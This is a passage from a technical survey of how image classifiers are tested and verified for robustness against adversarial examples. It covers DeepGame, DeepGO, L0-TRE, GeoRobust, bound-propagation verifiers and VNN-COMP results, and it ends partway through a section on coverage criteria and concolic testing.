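Wicker and colleagues then tried to make the network classify other images as green, leaving out those it already classified that way. The method succeeded on all 500 remaining images, changing an average of 3.23 values. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that a real car would have other sensors, but they had not found any network that was safe.

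Wicker and colleagues also used the method to answer a 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues, which argued that adversarial examples hardly matter for self-driving cars because they stop working when the camera moves. They photographed traffic lights in Oxford, altered the pictures to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed one and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO still identified the lights as ovens, microwaves or television screens. This shows that some adversarial examples survive a change of viewpoint, though a handful of photographs is too few to estimate how many do.

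### Maximum safe radius and feature robustness

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) turned this testing method into a verifier, DeepGame. As before, the feature player picks a feature, meaning a group of pixels, and the pixel player changes the image within it. The pixel player now always tries to reach an adversarial example by the shortest route, while the feature player either helps or resists. DeepGame computes a different quantity in each case.

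If the feature player helps the pixel player, they look for the smallest change anywhere in the image that alters its class. The result is the maximum safe radius, provided the features together cover all the pixels. If the feature player resists, it steers the pixel player towards features where the network is hard to fool, and the result is called feature robustness.

Take a speed limit sign with two features, the digits and the rim, and suppose for simplicity that the players get one round. The cheapest change that fools the network is 0.5 if it alters only the digits and 2 if it alters only the rim. Players who cooperate choose the digits and reach 0.5. A feature player who resists chooses the rim, so the pixel player has to pay 2. In symbols, cooperation computes

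min over features of (min over changes within the feature),

and competition computes

max over features of (min over changes within the feature).

The full game has many rounds, so a change can build up across several features.

The players' interests conflict only in the competitive version. In the cooperative version, both want the shortest distance, so one player could replace them, and finding the maximum safe radius is an ordinary minimisation. Splitting each move into a choice of feature and a choice of pixels still helps to organise the search, because an image has far fewer features than pixels. High feature robustness is a weaker assurance than a large safe radius. In the example, the network is hard to fool by changing the rim, but an attacker would change the digits instead.

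### The grid argument

Either game has a finite set of positions only because every move changes a pixel by the same amount, τ. The players can therefore reach only grid images, which differ from the original by a whole multiple of τ in each pixel, and not the images in between. DLV also skipped the images in between, and its conditions for ignoring them were impractical to check. DeepGame uses a Lipschitz constant to account for them.

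Let R be the true maximum safe radius and G the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. An adversarial example on the grid is still an adversarial example, so R is at most G.

To bound R from below, place a cell around each grid image, reaching half a step in each direction. Every image between the grid points lies in some cell. No pixel differs from the cell's centre by more than τ/2, so with n pixels the L2 distance from the centre is at most ½τ√n, or half the cell's diagonal. Now suppose that whenever the network classifies the centre correctly, it classifies the rest of the cell correctly too. An adversarial example at distance R must then lie in a cell whose centre is also adversarial, and that centre is at most half a diagonal further from the original. Therefore

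G − ½τ√n ≤ R ≤ G.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and √784 = 28. With a spacing of 0.1, the error is at most ½ × 0.1 × 28 = 1.4 in L2, 0.05 in L∞ and 39.2 in L1.

The assumption about cells is where the Lipschitz constant comes in. Let g be the correct class's smallest lead over any rival at the centre of a cell, and let K be the largest sum of the correct class's Lipschitz constant and a rival's, which limits how fast a lead can shrink. The class can't change within the cell as long as

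½τ√n × K < g.

With a lead of 2 points and K = 5, half the diagonal must be below 0.4. For 784 pixels, the spacing must then be below about 0.029, or seven of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. If the smallest K anyone can prove is 50, the spacing must be below 0.0029, which is finer than a single grey level.

The condition is hardest to meet near a class boundary, where leads are small. If two neighbouring grid images differ by one step of 0.1 in one pixel and only one is classified correctly, the lead at that image can be at most 0.1 × K, but the condition requires more than 1.4 × K. A finer grid doesn't remove this conflict, because both numbers shrink together. In L2, the condition therefore fails somewhere in any region that contains an adversarial grid image. The condition can still certify a smaller region that stops short of the boundary, and refining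 the grid lets that region grow. The conflict doesn't arise in L∞, because half a cell is smaller than one step.

### Bounds from above and below

The grid makes the problem finite but enormous. With a spacing of 0.1, each pixel can take eleven values from black to white, so there are 11⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10⁸¹⁶. DeepGame therefore keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer, tightens both as it runs, and can stop at any time with the current bounds.

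Wu and colleagues again use Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bounds. In the cooperative game, the distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, without a grid or a Lipschitz constant. In the competitive game, one adversarial example doesn't bound feature robustness, because the feature player might have chosen a different feature. An upper bound there requires a response to every choice the feature player could make.

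The lower bound in the cooperative game comes from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps a list of positions it has reached but not yet explored. For each one, it adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance still to go, then explores the position with the smallest total next. If the estimate is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining distance, the smallest total on the list is a lower bound on the distance to any adversarial grid image. This bound rises as the search goes on.

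It rises slowly, though. An MNIST digit has up to 1,568 grid images one step away, because each of its 784 pixels can go up or down. Changing two pixels by one step each gives about 1.2 million more, and changing three gives about 640 million. With a spacing of 0.1, three such changes amount to an L2 distance of only 0.17. A* therefore has to work through hundreds of millions of images to prove a very small radius, unless its estimates are good enough to let it skip most of them.

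For the competitive game, Wu and colleagues get lower bounds from alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs use to skip branches that can't change the value of the game. Suppose the search has already found that choosing the rim of the sign forces a distance of 2. While examining the digits, it finds an adversarial example at 0.5. Choosing the digits can't give the feature player more than 0.5, so the search drops that branch without looking for anything smaller.

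### What the bounds establish

In one MNIST case, after a few iterations, DeepGame had an upper bound of 2.84 on the maximum safe radius and a lower bound of 0.012. The upper bound comes from an actual adversarial example. The lower bound is equivalent to changing a single pixel by about three grey levels, which is too small to show that the network is robust.

The upper bound is more than 200 times the lower one. Within these bounds, the nearest adversarial example could be at a distance of 0.02, which would make the network extremely fragile at this image, or 2.8, which would make it fairly robust. A safety argument can rely only on the lower bound, 0.012. More running time would narrow the gap, but most of the progress has to come from raising the lower bound, where each small gain takes much longer than the last.

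A lower bound on the grid distance G must also be reduced by half a cell diagonal to give a lower bound on the true radius R. In L2, with all 784 pixels free to change, a bound of 0.012 would stay positive only if the grid spacing were below about 0.0009. As with DLV, the solution is to make one step equal one grey level, so that the grid contains every 8-bit version of the digit. The claim then covers only 8-bit images, which may well be all that matters for a camera, and the search has to cover a finer grid.

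Wu and colleagues also applied DeepGame to a CIFAR-10 image of a ship and to GTSRB, the dataset of German traffic signs on which DLV had produced its most alarming errors. They present traffic-sign recognition as an example of a safety-critical use. Each result applies to only one photograph, so a bound for a stop sign in sunshine doesn't carry over to the same sign in the rain.

DeepGame's upper bounds were competitive with those of existing attack algorithms, but that comparison used a grid spacing of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of that size can only turn a black pixel white or a white one black. The error bound, half the diagonal of a grid cell, would then be 14 in L2 for an MNIST digit, which is half the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. The bound is useless at this spacing, so the comparison is evidence that DeepGame finds adversarial examples well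 but has no bearing on its guarantees.

Those guarantees also depend on the Lipschitz constant, which Wu and colleagues assume is known. Networks with bounded inputs and the usual types of layer have one, but its value still has to be found. A natural way to estimate it is to sample many pairs of images and take the steepest change in score. This never gives too high a figure, but it gives one that is too low if the sample misses the steepest pair. If the estimate is 5 and the true value is 50, the cells will be ten times too wide. DeepGame could then miss a class change inside a cell and report a wrong safe radius without warning. An overestimate keeps the guarantees sound but requires a finer grid and a longer search.

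The black-box method had a similar weakness. Its safety theorem uses the smallest gap in confidence between any two images of different classes. When a network's scores vary continuously, two images on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, so this gap shrinks to zero and no spacing is small enough. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating the gap from the training and test images, which would give a positive number but not a bound, or computing it with the reachability analysis behind DeepGO, another tool from the group. Because the theorem depends on this gap, the guarantee requires more than the black-box access that the search needs.

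### The debt to probabilistic verification

DeepGame, by Wu and colleagues, keeps the two players from the earlier stochastic game but removes the nature player, which introduced chance. Every move therefore has a deterministic outcome, and the result is a distance with no probability attached.

They also considered the game trees too large for the methods that probabilistic verifiers use to solve such models. Wicker and colleagues had already estimated about 1000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) states for small images such as MNIST digits and 50000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for ImageNet photographs. By comparison, each of PRISM's Bluetooth models had about 3 × 10¹⁰ states. This ruled out value iteration, so the group turned to algorithms from game-playing and planning programs.

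So the group's background gave DeepGame a way to describe the problem, but not a way to solve it or a probabilistic guarantee. When nature chooses the pixels, the 2017 game averages its reward over random changes to an image, which is close to measuring the network's robustness to random noise. The group already had this probabilistic measure but chose the worst case when it built a verifier. That choice is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience with PRISM led naturally to probabilistic claims about networks.

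### Video and text

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) extended the cooperative game to networks that recognise actions in video. These networks have a convolutional part that processes each frame and a recurrent part that combines the frames in order. The players alter the optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each point moves from one frame to the next. One player picks a flow and the other changes values within it. The method measures distances between flows, so they reflect changes in motion as well as in appearance.

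A* still provides the lower bound, but a gradient-based search replaces Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bound. On UCF101, a collection of short action clips, a barely visible change to the flows made the network label a long jump as floor gymnastics with 86% confidence. For a clip of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 in L2 after 20 iterations, when the network labelled the clip as front crawl. The lower bound reached 52.95 after 1,000 iterations, so the gap is again a factor of about 100.

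The lower bound is slow in this version because A* uses the same fixed estimate of the remaining distance for every position. The estimate does not guide the search towards any direction, so A* works outwards from the original in order of distance. Each iteration takes minutes at first, and an update can take hours once the tree has grown. Restricting the changes to fewer flows speeds up convergence but leaves the other flows unexamined.

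Wu and Kwiatkowska describe every manipulation within 52.95 as "absolutely safe", including those between grid points. Their own error bound supports a weaker claim, because half the diagonal of a grid cell must first be subtracted from the 52.95. A single flow for a 224 by 224 frame has at least 50,176 values, so with a grid spacing of 1, half the diagonal would be at least 112, more than the whole bound. The spacing would need to be below about 0.47 for anything to remain after the subtraction. The Lipschitz condition also concerns distances between videos, while the grid consists of flows. The relationship between the two depends on the algorithm that extracts the flows, and Wu and Kwiatkowska leave this open.

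They also tried a more natural change, in which all the pixels of a frame brighten together. After 10 iterations, the lower bound was 548.68. This isn't comparable with the 52.95, because it allows only one kind of change and measures distance on the frames. But it may be the more useful result, since clouds and car headlights do change the brightness of a whole scene, and no natural process specifically produces the worst possible flow.

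In text, the moves are word replacements. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) represents each word as a vector and uses Monte Carlo tree search to compute the upper bound. Each level of the tree changes one more word. The search concentrates on replacements that cause the largest drop in the network's confidence. A filter then removes those that would make the sentence ungrammatical. It keeps words that are the same part of speech as the original, or another that fits, such as an adjective in place of a noun.

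Filtering can only make the upper bound larger, so the bound stays valid. However, the examples that pass the filter may not all be mistakes by the network. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review leaves the grammar intact, but a classifier that then changes its output is correct. It is usually safe to assume that a person would give an image's close neighbours the same class, but for text someone also has to check that each substitution preserves the meaning.

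## Lipschitz optimisation, and how the search methods compare with later verifiers

DeepGame needs a Lipschitz constant to cover the images between its grid points, and its grid is equally fine everywhere. The group's next verifier, DeepGO, uses the constant to choose where to sample next, so it can concentrate its samples where the network comes closest to a mistake.

In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) look for the smallest and largest values that a function of a network's outputs takes over a box of inputs. The function is continuous, so it also takes every value in between. Robustness is a special case, in which the function is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. If the smallest lead is above zero, the network assigns the correct class to every input in the box.

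### A lower envelope from samples

Suppose only one pixel varies, and the lead at a sampled value y is w(y). If K is a Lipschitz constant, the lead at any other value x is at least w(y) − K|x − y|. On a graph, this bound is an upside-down V with its tip at the sample. With several samples, the highest of the Vs at each point gives the best available bound:

H(x) = max over samples y of (w(y) − K|x − y|).

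H looks like the edge of a saw. It touches the true curve at the samples and dips between them. Between neighbouring samples a and b, the bottom of the dip has height

z = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

and lies at x = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a))/(2K).

DeepGO next samples at the deepest dip, which replaces that dip with two shallower ones. The value at the deepest remaining dip is a lower bound on the smallest lead, and the smallest value sampled so far is an upper bound. The search stops when the two bounds are within a chosen tolerance ε of each other.

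For example, let the lead be w(x) = 2x² − 3x + 1.5 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1. DeepGO isn't given this formula. It can only run the network at chosen points and use the bound K = 4 (the steepest slope is actually 3).

| Sample | Lead there | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends, 0 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.625 | 0.406 | −0.297 | 0.406 |
| 0.449 | 0.556 | −0.297 | 0.406 |
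| 0.801 | 0.380 | 0.042 | 0.380 |

The sample at 0.625 creates two equally deep dips, one on each side, so the lower bound can't rise until DeepGO has sampled both. The bound is then above zero, which proves that no value of this pixel changes the class. The true minimum is 0.375, at x = 0.75.

The quality of the proof depends on the Lipschitz constant K. Ruan and colleagues show how to bound the constants of common layers from their weights, and multiplying these bounds gives a value of K for the whole network. This product can be very large. If each of 19 layers had a constant of 2, K would be over 500,000, and the lower bound would dip too far between evaluated points to prove anything in reasonable time.

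DeepGO can therefore estimate K as it runs, by taking the steepest slope between neighbouring samples and multiplying it by a factor slightly above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't harm convergence, because sampling eventually finds the steepest slope. But the search stops after finitely many samples, which may be too few to find it. In the example, the slope between the two ends is 1. With a factor of 1.05, the next sample falls at 0.976, where the lead is 0.477. The two bounds are now within 0.05 of each other, the tolerance used in the image experiments, so the search ends with a minimum about 0.1 too high. If the whole curve were 0.4 lower, DeepGO would take the same samples and report the pixel as safe, even though some of its values change the class.

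### Several pixels at once

For two pixels, DeepGO runs one search inside another. The outer search picks a value for the first pixel. To find the height of its curve there, it runs a full inner search over the second pixel. Further pixels add further levels:

min over x₁ of (min over x₂ of ( … min over xₙ of w(x₁, …, xₙ))).

The errors from the inner searches add up, so eight levels each accurate to 0.01 can be off by 0.08 in total. The running time grows much faster than the error. At 20 samples per search, eight pixels would take 20⁸ runs of the network, or about 26 billion. An adaptive version needs fewer runs because it keeps all the inner searches open and adds each new sample to the most promising one.

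Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete in the number of input dimensions that change, whereas the running time of rival tools grows with the number of hidden units. DeepGO treats the network as a function to evaluate, so a larger network makes each evaluation slower but adds no new cases to search. This is an advantage when few inputs vary. Greater depth can reduce that advantage, because deeper networks can have larger Lipschitz constants, and a larger K means more samples.

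The main speed comparison tested DeepGO against Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool that alternates local search with an exact solver to find a network's output range. The networks had two inputs, and only single-input networks would have favoured DeepGO more.

| Layers | Neurons | Reluplex | SHERLOCK | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 min 55 s | 1.9 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 13 min 58 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
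| 1 | 500 | Timeout | 17.8 s | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | Timeout | 7.6 s | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | Timeout | 7 min 58 s | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | Timeout | 9 min 48 s | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was on average 36 times faster than SHERLOCK, but almost all of that gain comes from the networks in the last two rows. On the other four, DeepGO was between 1.4 and 5 times faster. Ruan and colleagues took the competitors' times from the SHERLOCK paper and trained their own networks on its data, so the tools apparently didn't run on identical networks. However, DeepGO ran on a weaker machine, a laptop, while its competitors ran on a 23-core workstation.

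On images, they tested seven networks with up to 19 layers, using MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They chose four patches of eight pixels by hand and let those pixels take any value. No network was safe for every image and patch. For one image of a 9, one network's confidence could fall to 1.8%, and it then read the digit as an 8. For one image of a 0, another network's confidence stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so no change to that patch could alter the answer.

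This is a stronger kind of claim than DLV's, since it covers all real values of the eight pixels. But the other 188 pixels stay fixed, and the four patches are only four of about 47 trillion ways to choose eight pixels from 196, so an attacker could choose a different set.

### Counting pixels

The follow-up paper, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018), measures distance in L0, the number of values changed, which the 2019 conference version calls the Hamming distance. Its tool, L0-TRE, tries every small set of pixels, starting with single pixels, then pairs, then sets of three. For each set, it runs through a grid of values and records the largest fall in the network's confidence in the correct class. If no set of t pixels can change the class, t becomes the lower bound. To get an upper bound, L0-TRE applies the most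 damaging changes together until the network makes a mistake, then removes any that were unnecessary.

The grid leaves gaps between its points, as DeepGame's does, but they are much smaller because so few pixels vary. With a spacing of 0.1, half a cell's diagonal is 0.07 in L2 when two pixels vary and 1.4 when all 784 pixels of a digit do. The number of pixel sets limits the method. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. At ten values per pixel, the triples alone would need about 80 billion runs of the network. Ruan and colleagues stopped at pairs for full-size digits and at triples for 14 by 14 digits.

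For many networks that is far enough, because they fail after only a few pixels are changed. On 5,300 of the small digits, the average safe radius was 2.1 pixels, and the estimate from single pixels alone was 1.97. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE fooled the network by changing 2.62 pixels on average. It was 1,050 times faster than DLV on MNIST and 357 times faster than the group's 2017 black-box game. Running the network on many images in parallel on a graphics processor accounts for a factor of about 38 in the speedup.

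The lower bound, as Ruan and colleagues describe it, can miss a misclassification when there are three or more classes. L0-TRE finds the image in which the correct class loses the most confidence and checks only whether that image is still classified correctly. The correct class might drop to 40% in that image and still beat two rivals on 30% each, while in another image it drops only to 45% but loses to a rival on 50%. Searching for the correct class's smallest lead over any rival, as DeepGO's safety check does, would avoid the problem.

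The "global" in the title refers to an average over test images, which Ruan and colleagues treat as random draws from the input distribution. Each image has a worst-case radius, and the average measures its typical size. It gives no guarantee for any particular new image.

### Rotation, shift and scale

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixels, often by a lot, so a guarantee for small pixel changes rarely covers rotation. But a single number, the angle, describes the rotation. Scaling adds a second number, and horizontal and vertical shifts add two more. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) search these four dimensions instead of the 150,528 pixel values of a typical ImageNet input.

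Their tool, GeoRobust, builds on DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that doesn't require a known Lipschitz constant K. It evaluates the lead at the centre of the search space, cuts the space into thirds, and evaluates the new centres. It then splits the boxes that could hold the lowest value for some possible K. A small K favours boxes whose centres already have a low lead, while a large K favours big, unexplored boxes. Every round splits at least one box of the largest size, so the search eventually reaches every region.

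The error bound also depends on the Lipschitz constant K: after T rounds in n dimensions, the error is below K(T + 1)^(−1/n). With K = 4 and all four dimensions, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 2.6 million rounds. The runs took an average of 4.5 seconds per image on ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, so the theorem gives them no useful bound. GeoRobust instead estimates a lower bound from the steepest slope it has found and counts an image as verified if the estimate is above zero. This estimate has the same weakness as DeepGO's estimated K, so "verified" here means well-supported rather than proved.

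The evidence is fairly good in one dimension, where GeoRobust's verified accuracy exactly matched that of a dense grid search on five tests with rotation or scaling alone. The evidence is less clear for large networks and combined changes. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers against rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. The best, a large transformer called BEiT, classified 85.6% of the original images correctly. It classified 65.6% correctly under attack, and GeoRobust verified 58.2%. Swin, another transformer, classified 34.6% correctly under attack, and GeoRobust verified 13.2%, which leaves about a fifth of the images undecided.

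### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Most leading verifiers now use the network's weights to carry bounds through it layer by layer. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z lies between −1 and 3. Over that range, its output, max(0, z), never rises above the line 0.75(z + 1), which joins the two ends of its graph. A verifier can bound every unit with one line above and another below, then combine the lines into a lower bound on the lead. The region is safe if that bound is above zero.

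If it isn't, the verifier splits the problem. At z = 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 when the true output is 0, and this slack may be why the proof failed. Splitting the unit into its two linear cases, as Reluplex does, removes the slack. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier bounds each case separately, drops those it has proved safe, and splits the rest again. DeepGO's saw-tooth search does much the same with the input range, but its bound comes from one number, K, for the whole box. Bound propagation computes new bounds for each piece, and these usually tighten as the pieces shrink.

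The annual competition shows how much verifiers have improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second. Three tools solved all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within about two minutes each, whereas some of these questions took days when Reluplex's developers first posed them.

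The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an architecture with 138 million parameters that DLV had partly searched in 2016. Its 18 cases range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN must have solved at least some of them, given its total score.

The overall success rate of 94% overstates how well the tools perform, partly because nearly a third of the cases concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. On a benchmark chosen to be hard, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 cases. The tools also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once.

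DLV, DeepGame and DeepGO were not among the 2026 entrants. All three predate the competition, which began in 2020, though they may have been entered in an earlier year. Without a shared test, the methods can only be compared by what each has proved. DeepGame's lower bound for one MNIST digit was 0.012 in L2. α,β-CROWN proved that a CIFAR-10 network still classifies 66% of 10,000 test images correctly when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. These changes can reach 0.43 in L2. The norms differ, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained to make proofs easier, but bound propagation is clearly ahead for small changes to all pixels.

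### What black-box search still offers

A method that only queries the network can run on any model, even one whose weights are secret or whose layers no verifier supports. The networks in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark for vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another benchmark, on image generation, also includes vision transformers, and its networks have up to 68 million parameters and five varying inputs. GeoRobust, which varies four numbers, ran on a vision transformer with 300 million parameters. It also returns the worst rotation it has found, which an engineer can inspect or use in training, whereas a verifier that fails to find a proof may return only "unknown".

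Search methods have less of an advantage on low-dimensional problems than they used to. One competition benchmark places a second network in front of a digit classifier to produce sheared versions of an image, so that a verifier can analyse both as a single network with few varying inputs. Black-box search is still better mainly when the model is too large for bound propagation or its weights are unavailable. Judging by its title, *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), whose authors include Ruan and Huang, continued in this direction.

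Sampling alone can't prove a network safe. Finitely many samples can't rule out a sharp dip between them unless something limits the slope, and a trustworthy limit has to come from the weights. SobolBox, a black-box entrant in 2026, spreads samples evenly over the input box, refines the most promising ones, and answers "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks it solved 157 of 186 cases without an error, but across the regular track it solved only 559.

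Two other entrants, NNV and n2v from Vanderbilt University, combine exact methods with conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. NNV's developers say they added conformal prediction because it scales better to large networks. Huang gives the same reason for his group's change of direction.

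## Coverage criteria and concolic testing for feed-forward networks

By 2018, the limits of proof had led the two groups to add testing to their methods. Software engineers usually test programs rather than prove them correct. To judge whether they have tested enough, they use a coverage criterion, a rule that specifies which parts of the program the tests must exercise. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021) say in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* that testing can handle networks too large for verification. However, testing can only find faults, not rule them out. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) accept this limit in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* and say that testing improves confidence in a network in the same way that it does for conventional software.

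Another reason for using coverage criteria was that certifiers already know how to read coverage figures, which safety standards for aircraft and car software call for. *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper by Sun, Huang and colleagues, adapted the strictest of these coverage measures to neural networks. Three of its six authors worked at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, and the ministry paid for part of the work. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that such criteria are more likely to be adopted for certification because they resemble the established ones.

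### Neuron coverage

Ordinary code coverage gives almost no information about a network, because the program performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so one test exercises nearly every line. Huang, in slides also called *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, identifies the ReLU unit as the one useful exception. It passes on its weighted sum only if the sum is positive, so the line of code that does this runs for some images and not for others.

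Neuron coverage requires this line to run at least once for every hidden neuron. Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced the measure in 2017 with DeepXplore, a testing tool. A neuron is active on a test if its weighted sum is positive, and

neuron coverage = neurons active on at least one test / all hidden neurons.

If one image activates 40 of 100 neurons and a second activates 25 others, neuron coverage is 65%. Sun and colleagues note that a few training images can bring it to 100%, which makes the measure too easy to satisfy. It also ignores how neurons act together.

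At the other extreme, a tester could require a test for every activation pattern, meaning every combination of active and inactive neurons. One of the small networks in Sun and colleagues' experiments has 152 hidden neurons, which allow up to 2¹⁵² patterns, or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Even one test for each pattern would not prove the network safe, because the network can classify two inputs with the same pattern differently.

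### From aircraft software to neurons

Sun and colleagues looked for a compromise in modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation guidance uses for the most critical software. A decision in a program often depends on several true-or-false conditions, and MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Their example is a decision that is true when c ≠ 4 and either a > 3 or b = 0.

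| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 together give each condition and the decision both values. But all three conditions change between them, so we can't tell which one changed the decision. Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the condition on a, tests 3 and 4 only in the condition on b, and tests 1 and 4 only in the condition on c. The decision also changes within each of these three pairs.

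Sun and colleagues treat each neuron in a network as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive when the neuron is active and negative when it is inactive. They define four criteria because a neuron's value can also change greatly without changing sign. In each criterion's name, the first word refers to the condition and the second to the decision.

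A small network shows the difference. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, a and b, whose weighted sums are x − y and x + y. Their ReLU outputs feed a neuron d in the next layer, whose weighted sum is 3a − b + 1. Each row of the table gives two tests that cover the pair (a, d).

| Criterion | Condition a | Decision d | Two tests (x, y) | Weighted sum of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Changes sign | Changes sign | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 3 and −3 |
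| Value-sign | Changes value only | Changes sign | (3, 1) and (3, 2) | 3 and −1 |
| Sign-value | Changes sign | Changes value only | (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) | 0.5 and 2 |
| Value-value | Changes value only | Changes value only | (0.5, 0) and (5, 0) | 2 and 11 |

In every row, the other condition, b, must keep its sign. In the first test of the sign-sign row, the sum is 2 for a and 4 for b, so the sum for d is 3 × 2 − 4 + 1 = 3. In the second test, the sum for a is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the sum for b is still 4, so the sum for d is 0 − 4 + 1 = −3. Since b did not change, the change in a must have switched d off.

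The tester sets how large a change in value must be. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage.

The sign-sign criterion is weaker than MC/DC, however, because it fixes only the signs of the other neurons and lets their values change. Between the tests (0.5, 0) and (2, 2.5), for example, the sum for a goes from 0.5 to −0.5, b stays positive, and d goes from 2 to −3.5, so the tests count as covering the pair. But b also rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and this rise makes d negative. Changing b alone would lower d to −2, while changing a alone would only lower it to 0.5.

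Sun and colleagues' example has the same weakness. A decision neuron falls from 0.8 to −14, and they attribute this to a condition neuron that switches off. But the whole −14 comes from a different neuron, which rises from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7. A true-or-false condition in a program can't change in this way without changing its truth value.

Sign-sign coverage is still much more demanding than neuron coverage. Full sign-sign coverage requires every hidden neuron to change sign, so each must be active in at least one test. The 152-neuron network has three hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. For larger networks, Sun and colleagues replace single neurons with groups, which they call features.

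### The concolic loop

Random images rarely satisfy requirements this specific. Concolic testing, an established technique for ordinary programs, combines concrete runs on particular inputs with symbolic analysis, which describes a whole set of inputs by formulas. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to networks for the first time. Kwiatkowska, Huang and Ruan were among the authors. Their method starts from at least one correctly classified image and a list of requirements, such as "activate this neuron", and repeats five steps:

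1. Run the network on the current tests and cross off the requirements they satisfy.
2. Rank the remaining requirements by how close a test came to satisfying them, and pick the most promising test and requirement.
3. Fix an activation pattern that would satisfy the requirement.
4. Solve for the nearest input with that pattern.
5. Check that the new input is close enough to a known image, and add it to the tests if it is.

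If a requirement uses up its time budget, the tool records a failure and moves on.

For neuron coverage, the method ranks inactive neurons by how close their weighted sums are to zero, so −1 comes before −100. But the scale of these sums differs between layers. If the sums in one layer go down to −10 and those in the next to −100, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is closer to activation, relative to its layer's range, than one at −1 in the first. Sun and colleagues therefore multiply each sum by a factor for its layer, estimated from sample inputs. For sign-sign coverage, the method picks the condition neuron closest to changing sign.

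Reluplex sometimes has to try both linear cases of a ReLU unit. Fixing the pattern settles the case in advance, which leaves a purely linear problem. In the small network above, suppose the current test is (1, 2) and the requirement is to activate d. The sums for a and b are −1 and 3, so a is inactive, b is active, and d has a sum of −2. The method keeps a inactive and b active, so a outputs 0, b outputs x + y, and the sum for d becomes 1 − x − y.

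The nearest input in L∞ is now the solution to a problem without ReLUs:

minimise t, subject to
|x − 1| ≤ t and |y − 2| ≤ t,
x − y < 0 and x + y ≥ 0,
1 − x − y ≥ 0.

The first line of constraints limits the change to each input, the second keeps a and b in their fixed states, and the third activates d. (Sun and colleagues count a sum of exactly 0 as active.) Each absolute value stands for two linear inequalities, so this is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle well. The answer is (0, 1), at a distance of 1. On three fully connected networks for handwritten digits, such problems had about 3,300 to 3,900 constraints and took under a second each.

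The answer is the nearest input only among those with the chosen pattern. At (1.84, 1.16), only 0.84 away, both a and d become active, but the solver does not search that case. So when the solver finds no solution, another pattern may still meet the requirement.

Linear programming suits L∞ but not L2, whose squares are not linear. For L0, Sun and colleagues use the search method behind L0-TRE instead.

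When the loop ends, an oracle decides whether each test has passed by comparing the new input with the nearest known image. If the network gives them different classes, the new input counts as an adversarial example. As with DLV, this assumes that a person would give both the same class.

### What the concolic tests found

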